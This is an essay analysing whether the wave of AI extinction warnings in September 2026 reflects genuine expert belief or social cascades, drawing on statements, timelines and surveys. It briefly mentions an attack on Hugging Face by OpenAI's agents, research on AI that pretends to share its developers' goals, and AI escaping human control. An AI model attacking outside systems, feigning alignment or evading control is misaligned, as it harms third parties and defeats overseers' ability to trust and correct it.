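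The comments some signatories add are more useful than the names. *Pacing the Frontier* has 76 personal comments, from about 6% of those who signed. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI systems could do and wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, cited her team's own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Most other signatories did not produce this evidence themselves.

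Other comments refer to public signals. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, described being repeatedly surprised over a decade in AI, then mentioned that prominent leaders had already supported being able to slow down. The first reason alone may have been enough for her, but we can't tell from her comment. The people who commented probably had the most to say, so the 94% who didn't may have relied more on colleagues.

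### September 2026, day by day

The warnings of September 2026 are easier to put in order because individual posts have times as well as dates. They began on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US Eastern time. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the week, reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. In seven posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote in one of them that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

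Zeteo reproduced several of the responses with their times. Measured from that post, they came in this order:

| Speaker | Time after Coxon's post | Responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Coxon |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | Hubinger |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Another user of X |

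Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within a decade. Wolfe said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the current pace. Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Thomas said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

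By Wednesday 9 September, Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). When the BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure that day, he called it "not unreasonable". Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same day. Chivers reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

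On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and proposed coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who head rival companies, agreed within hours. On Sunday, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

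These warnings did not coincide by chance. Zeteo counted nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who spoke out within 72 hours. If such warnings came independently, at an average of one a week, the probability of eight more in the three days after Coxon's would be about one in 50 million. Most were openly responding to Coxon or Hubinger, as we would expect in a chain.

A new technical discovery is a poor explanation for the timing of that week's warnings. Amodei gave two reasons for his essay. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helped to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had become public at the end of July. Anthropic had also just published a report on criminals and others who misused its models. But it mostly concerned what people did with AI, and Coxon was worried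 about AI acting beyond anyone's control.

The summer's events may still have made the public more receptive to warnings. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings failed to cause widespread alarm because the public wasn't ready for them. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs changed that, so a fairly ordinary resignation could set off alarm. Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026.

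Paddo instead attributes the gap to senior colleagues publicly confirming what Coxon had said. Hubinger's reply had 40 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, compared with 24 million for the post it quoted. Both explanations could be right. Paddo also treats the three resignations as having the same message, which overstates their similarity. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and readers may react more strongly to a claim that the builders expect to kill everyone.

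### Old beliefs and new ones

If concern itself had spread from Coxon to the others, most of them should have had little to say about extinction before September. Most of the better-known speakers had said a good deal:

| Speaker | In September 2026 | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Called more than 10% "not unreasonable" | Estimates of 10–20%, and once above 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade | A 2019 paper on how AI could pretend to share its developers' goals |
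| Paul Christiano | Loss of control possible very soon | A 2016 paper on AI safety and numerical estimates in 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Companies should slow down | The same 2016 paper, the extinction statement and a 25% chance of a very bad outcome |
| Elon Musk | Supported Amodei | The pause letter and estimates of up to 20% |
| Sam Altman | Supported Amodei | A remark in 2015 and the extinction statement |
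| Demis Hassabis | Supported Amodei | The extinction statement |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Called for "extreme caution" | *Pacing the Frontier* |

None of these eight could have got the basic worry from Coxon. Axios had collected many of the earlier estimates, and *On AI Doom* quotes Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world but create great companies in the meantime. Bensinger and colleagues date Hinton's figure of above 50% to April 2024, and his later answer to the BBC was, if anything, a little less alarming. Alex Turner, a ninth speaker, had left Google DeepMind in June and wrote that preventing AI from killing everyone had been his "day job".

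For most of these people, then, September changed what they were willing to say or how many people heard it. Paddo calls the episode a preference cascade, a term borrowed from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in which people reveal views they already hold because others have done so. The term fits less famous employees such as Thomas fairly well, since he wrote as if he had been frightened for some time, but it fits Hinton and Musk badly because they had never kept quiet.

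Two of the changes do concern beliefs. Christiano had thought for years that catastrophe was possible, but he now thought it might be close. Amodei had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of powerful ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were capable enough for extra time to be useful, a technical reason unrelated to a colleague's resignation.

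The timing of the essay also suggests that Coxon did not cause it. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published 3,800 words that included a three-step plan and a new commitment to let outsiders work inside the company. He could have written the essay in that time, but the commitment probably took longer to arrange. It is also hard to explain how quickly rival executives agreed by persuasion alone. Either they already held similar views or they knew about the essay in advance. Paddo describes the launch as coordinated.

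The old records make the September warnings less valuable as new evidence. An onlooker who already knew that Hinton's estimate was 10–20% learned almost nothing from hearing that 10% was reasonable. Someone who had never heard of him should certainly have taken notice, but the reason to do so was what Hinton had learned by 2023. Treating every statement that week as new evidence would be the naive counting that Eyster and Rabin described.

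Coxon, Hubinger, Wang and Turner also all reported that many AI researchers shared the fear. If they had in mind the same few hundred people in San Francisco and London, their reports would be good evidence about what that group believes, but much weaker evidence about AI.

### Did companies or the press create the alarm?

Some critics argue that companies promote stories about doom to sell their products, and that the press repeats them because frightened people keep reading. On this view, experts were not revealing what they had learned. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

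Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men who build machines the rest of us cannot understand, and that journalists have few resources for challenging it. Ball thinks the builders may now believe the myth themselves. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) blames advertising-dependent media companies for repeating unsupported claims from inexperienced people. Bode points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about four months, and says that other young researchers then "suddenly found their voice and piled on".

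Concern about AI risk arose well before AI companies had products to sell, which suggests that they did not invent it to sell them. Ball traces it through Stephen Hawking's warnings and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amodei and Christiano published their safety paper in 2016, about five years before Amodei and others founded Anthropic. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is sceptical of the current alarm and notes the approaching share sales, but accepts that such worries helped motivate many of the laboratories' founders.

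A company can choose to publicise a long-held belief when doing so is good for business. The dates don't rule this out, because Anthropic was preparing its share sale the same week Amodei called for a slowdown. But other details fit a marketing campaign poorly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. In its official response to CBS, Anthropic praised its safeguards and did not repeat Hubinger's warning. A company running such a campaign would also be unlikely to want an employee to tell investors that it had no clear plan to keep its future products under control.

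Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but we can infer little from it about Amodei's motives. It also doesn't resolve Ball's question, because Ball accepts that the builders may be sincere and asks why they believe what they do. Someone who has spent years hearing that their work will transform the world may find it easy to believe that it could also end the world.

There was certainly some planning. Besides the *Wall Street Journal* interview, paddo mentions three AI policy accounts that shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had told safety groups about it in advance. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees a coordinated effort by a network of people who share beliefs about humanity's future. Lambert and paddo reply that people who resign with a message normally arrange publicity, and Lambert doubts that anyone expected this message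 to spread so far.

Any allies who had agreed beforehand to speak that evening were neither learning from Coxon nor reacting to a new discovery, so their speed shows only that they were prepared. Such planning could explain the first accounts to share the thread. It fits Hubinger's remark less well, since Axios says many people took it for a disastrous public relations slip.

Bode's criticism of the press is more plausible as an explanation of how the public heard the warning than of why researchers believed it. News coverage, beginning with the *Journal*, plainly helped spread the warning. But the posts reached 100 million people overnight, before most newspapers and broadcasters had said much, and experts had already been concerned for years. Amplification could still have made the agreement among experts look broader than it was. When a programme invites Hinton to confirm Hubinger's estimate,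 the audience hears from one more worried expert, while the many researchers who think the risk is tiny are less likely to be invited because they have no news to announce.

### What a date can rule out

Dates can rule out some copying with near certainty. If Amodei was publishing on AI safety in 2016, he did not get the idea from a resignation in 2026. Showing that copying did happen is far harder. Wolfe replied to Hubinger's post, so he had read it, but he may have held the same opinion for years. He also declined to adopt Hubinger's number, which suggests some independence.

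An earlier warning may also have been copied from one before it. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), an essay by a computer engineer, calls Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon passed the fear on but was not its source, and had probably caught it from somebody else. The essay adds that the number of frightened experts then becomes a kind of evidence in itself, which makes it harder for others to disagree.

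The early records don't refute this. Amodei and Christiano wrote their 2016 paper together, so even that paper isn't evidence of two separate discoveries. Lambert describes a "religious energy" among employees of the leading laboratories and thinks it distorts their forecasts. A new employee could absorb a colleague's fear in 2024, keep it private until September 2026, and then look in the public record like an independent-minded person finally speaking out.

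If the errors of nine such speakers had a correlation of 0.5, the nine would count as fewer than two independent judges. This would be true whether they spoke within one week or over nine years. So speakers can look more independent than they are if their warnings are spread out, or less independent if the warnings come close together.

The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* presumably know when each person signed and which names they could already see. If employees who saw no famous names were nearly as likely to sign as those who saw several, deference to famous colleagues would be a poor explanation for the list. To find out when the concern began, researchers would need private records of people's risk estimates from before the statements appeared, such as old forecasts, emails or confidential survey answers.

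## Private opinion against public statements

A few confidential surveys recorded what people thought about AI risk before the well-known statements appeared. If people gave lower estimates of the risk in private than in public, that would suggest conformity. Higher private estimates would suggest that people had been hiding their concern.

None of the surveys below compared anonymous and named answers to the same question, but they allow rougher comparisons, such as between anonymous estimates and those that people had already given in public, or between researchers' own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views. Answers may also differ depending on whether a survey mentions extinction. For the general public, behaviour such as protesting can serve as a check on what people say.

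### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 contested statements and guessed how many others in the field would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

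The version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues published in 2023 puts the guesses beside the answers:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
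| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

The average guess of how much of the field feared catastrophe was almost exactly right. If a third of the field had been hiding a fear that everyone else seemed to ridicule, the guesses would probably have been too low.

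But the average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are not. If 55% of respondents had guessed 0–20% and the other 45% had guessed 60–80%, nobody would have been right, but the average, using the midpoint of each band, would still have been 37%. Across all the statements, individual guesses missed by roughly 20 points, and people who felt completely confident did slightly worse than everyone else. People who don't know the answer also tend to guess near 50%, which raises the average guess for an unpopular view and lowers it for a popular one. This could have hidden a real tendency to underestimate colleagues' fear of catastrophe, and it may explain much of the 16-point shortfall on revolutionary change.

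The word "plausible" is also ambiguous. One reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, pointed out that it might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. According to the organiser, some respondents were thinking of unreliable software that launches weapons, which is a different risk from an AI that escapes human control. Others rejected the comparison with nuclear war as too strong but would have agreed with something milder. Agreement didn't require pessimism, since 23% of respondents thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that their field would do more good than harm.

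Michael and colleagues warn that the answers may lie "between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Someone might agree with a statement because their side of an argument supports it, and anonymity would not prevent that.

### Estimates without names

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. Bensinger published the answers without names.

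A commenter compared these figures with about 15 earlier estimates, many from people at the same organisations, and ranked them roughly fourth highest. Bensinger had suspected that people were more worried than they let on. He argued that someone who calls a danger improbable but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot". He added that public estimates could start a small cascade. If the first person to publish one happened to be an optimist, other optimists might feel encouraged and pessimists might keep quiet.

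Another participant in the discussion had done something similar. In two conversations with people who might have found high numbers off-putting, this person gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years, and noticed only afterwards.

But anonymity probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than Bensinger's. In one from 2020, 75 people put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. MIRI's staff gave Bensinger an average answer of 80%. They made up 19% of the people who named an employer in his survey, but only 2% in the 2020 one. Without them and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, five points above the 2020 mean. The 2020 form also offered 14 answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that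 low answers were normal.

In 2017 Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future. In the survey, 11 out of 19 did, or 58%. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would have included 11 or fewer such researchers only about 2% of the time. Opinions may have shifted in four years, but Bensinger, who was at the centre of the worried community, seems to have overestimated how worried it was. Even Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who studies these opinions professionally, told Scientific American that she didn't know all her colleagues' beliefs about existential risk.

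In a February 2026 survey taken before an invitation-only summit, 59 AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Prominent people, including Amodei (25%) and Hinton (10–20%), had already given similar estimates publicly. If such people had been exaggerating in public, unattributed answers from the same circles would probably be noticeably lower.

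The 59 respondents were only those who agreed to let the organisers share their answers, so anyone with an embarrassing opinion could withhold it. They also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not be a bad outcome. Respondents who gave high estimates did not always treat the danger as a priority. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards devoting less of the community's effort to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards devoting more to the risk of people using AI to seize power.

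### A probability and a main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The survey did not ask for probabilities. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

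Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, found no dominant worry. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

That category is rather narrow. Answers about high-stakes decisions by AI that might not share our interests went under "alignment and control", which had 4.0%, and another 1.0% of answers concerned disempowerment. Since an answer could be counted in more than one category, up to a limit of three, these three categories together cover at most 8.4% of respondents, which is more than double the headline figure but still a small minority.

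This is compatible with the much greater concern that researchers express when asked for a probability in a survey. Suppose 40% of AI researchers would give extinction at least a 10% chance if asked. If one in twelve of that 40% also considered it their greatest worry, about 3.3% of all researchers would name it in response to an open question.

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had more immediate worries too. More than half thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian rule and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

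O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is partly right, since many of the numbers may be guesses. But a question that lets researchers name only one worry cannot be used to distinguish someone who thinks extinction is impossible from someone who puts it at 10% and worries more about elections.

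The answers also depended on what people expected from the technology. About half of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest.

The open answers are fairly good evidence against widespread hidden fear among researchers. The extinction statement was already a year old in the summer of 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues quote the answers without naming the respondents, so a researcher who was secretly terrified could easily have said so. Only about 8% of the people contacted took part, and they included scientists who merely use AI in other fields. The survey could therefore have missed a small, frightened group at the leading companies, but it probably did not miss a large one among researchers in general.

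### Was dismissal the conformist view?

People can also copy each other's lack of concern. Perhaps AI researchers used to dismiss the danger because everyone else did, and the recent warnings came from people who had stopped conforming.

In polls from 2012–13 and 2016, AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent, years before most of the field said anything in public. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online essay, criticizes researchers' tone on social media and in mainstream venues as "wildly out of step" with survey results in which about half saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. One reader doubted that the survey data supported this conclusion.

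The reader's doubt seems justified. Private estimates above zero show that public dismissal was often more confident than it should have been, but they don't show that people were afraid to speak. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and tells a journalist that it is very unlikely isn't hiding anything. Neither is someone who has never thought about the subject, writes 10% on a form, and then goes back to work.

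If ridicule had been the main cause, NLP researchers would probably have underestimated how many colleagues feared a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60% chance their average guess would be at least ten points too low if ridicule had silenced most of the worried researchers, and a 25% chance otherwise. Their guess was accurate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.53. Someone who began at even odds would then give the ridicule explanation a probability of about 35%. The tendency to guess near 50% makes the true ratio closer to 1, so the evidence against that explanation is weaker than this calculation suggests.

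Ridicule and career worries played some part. Michael and colleagues note that a young researcher may avoid an important topic if the field doesn't seem to value it. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with insults such as "doomer" for one side and "accelerationist" for the other. Because optimists are insulted too, they may also have a reason to keep quiet.

A better explanation for most of the earlier silence is that researchers had hardly looked into the risk. A researcher who saw that no respected colleague spent time on extinction could reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth a month of reading, and this neglect would give the next researcher more reason to conclude the same. This would be an information cascade, and a particularly easy one to join because dismissing a danger requires no action. Bengio's account of changing his mind fits this explanation well, because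 he changed it when the technology surprised him rather than when it became safe to speak.

If this is right, the field's earlier calm was poor evidence that AI was safe, since researchers were taking their cue from one another. Anyone who discounts today's warnings because the experts may be copying one another should discount the earlier lack of warnings for the same reason.

### Guarded speech in the laboratories

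The evidence for hidden concern is stronger within the companies. In one of the September posts that Zeteo reproduced, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Bensinger had suspected the same motive five years earlier. Zeteo remarked that Coxon's colleagues agreed as if they had long known of the dangers and kept quiet.

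Coxon's post named none of these people, and somebody about to resign over safety may remember the frightened conversations better than the relaxed ones. The colleagues who replied mostly confirmed that researchers are afraid, but did not say that their bosses tone down interviews. However, a little private evidence predates the public warnings. The small group of OpenAI employees in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave an average of about 21%, when few people at the company were saying anything similar in public.

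Joint statements also tone down people's views, because the text has to suit the most cautious signatory. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the cautiously worded *Pacing the Frontier* and then wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. A mild statement is therefore weak evidence that its signatories are only mildly worried.

John Schulman signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge, a reason that makes most sense if people were partly unsure whether others saw a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the staff of two rival companies would each support a slowdown only if the other company's staff did too. If a pollster told each group in confidence that the other agreed, both might still hesitate, because neither would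 know whether the other had been told. A public list removes that doubt, because everyone can see that everyone else can read it. Michael and colleagues similarly claimed that their survey let NLP researchers "know that we know" that AGI was controversial.

Some of the private behaviour that Coxon described fits poorly with a fear of extinction. In a BBC interview recounted by SmarterArticles, Coxon said that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. A house in the country might help during riots or a long power cut, but it would be useless if AI killed everyone. These colleagues may fear a lesser disaster, or they may be frightened and not have thought it through.

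Some employees may also be hiding doubts. An employee who finds the idea that AI could cause extinction absurd may not want to say so at a company whose chief executive warns about catastrophe, especially if friends there work on preventing it. Coxon probably would not have heard from such people, and they would have had no reason to join the thread.

### Three firings at OpenAI

Employees will be more guarded if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but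 gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three also say they fear that OpenAI will retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this.

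Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute from these accounts, because a firm can have good reasons to protect confidential material but can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. What the remaining staff believe matters more for the gap between private and public opinion. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that their removal will make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's version is entirely accurate, because most employees do not know the details and may prefer not to test what is allowed.

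A drop in public warnings from OpenAI after October would therefore be hard to interpret. Staff might be less worried, or equally worried but more cautious about speaking publicly. If warnings from other laboratories continued at the old rate, caution would be the more likely explanation.

An anonymous survey of staff would help, but employees who fear for their jobs may not believe it is anonymous. Political scientists sometimes use a list experiment in such cases. A researcher would show a random half of the staff four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "AI is more likely than most of my colleagues admit to cause human extinction". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with, so hardly any answer would expose an individual's opinion. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the staff would agree with the extra statement.

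The method needs a lot of people. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The method could detect hidden doubt just as well as hidden fear if the researcher changed the extra statement to "Talk of extinction is exaggerated".

### A frightened public that stays at home

The general public sounds more alarmed about AI than it acts. In the October 2025 YouGov survey about the destruction of humanity, 63% thought AI at least somewhat likely to escape human control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what one of the two campaign groups behind the march called the largest AI safety protest ever organised. Fear of AI has led few people to build campaign groups, start boycotts or vote on that single issue. SmarterArticles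 argues that majorities with real convictions do these things, as opponents of indoor smoking and supporters of same-sex marriage did.

The comparison is a little unfair because the polls are American, while the march was British and took place six months before the September warnings. Those other movements also had decades to grow. Using a chatbot does not show that someone's fear is insincere, because one person giving it up would not make extinction less likely. Similarly, a worried person can see that one more marcher would change almost nothing, and may also doubt that a crowd in London could influence a company in San Francisco.

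Voting takes less effort than marching, but a voter has only one ballot for many issues. Of the 16 national problems on a Gallup list in March 2026, healthcare ranked first, with 61% of Americans worrying about it a great deal. Gallup chose the list and did not include AI, so respondents could not rate it, though SmarterArticles emphasizes AI's absence. A voter could also sincerely fear extinction but find that the candidates in their district had the same policy on it.

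Surveys about AI itself better show the public's priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with British adults who had chosen from a similar list of possible harms in 2023. Both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The public was more pessimistic overall, with 28% saying that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

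In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Supporting a pause in a poll takes no effort, so many people may hold this opinion loosely. But they are unlikely to be faking it, because an online questionnaire puts very little social pressure on them and nobody they might want to impress sees their answers.

### The direction of the gap

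| Population | Public expression compared with private opinion | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Before 2023, more dismissive than their anonymous estimates | Inattention, with some fear of ridicule |
| Laboratory staff | Milder, according to insiders | Suppression that was ending in 2026 and may return |
| Signatories and leaders | Similar numbers, often in milder words | Sincere belief, with little sign of exaggeration |
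| General public | Stated fear stronger than behaviour | Sincere belief with low priority, probably taken from others |

None of the surveys in this report found experts more worried in public than in private, which counts against a reputational cascade as the main cause of the warnings. The evidence is weakest for laboratory staff, who know the most about unreleased systems, because outsiders learn about their private opinions mainly from colleagues who were alarmed enough to speak out.
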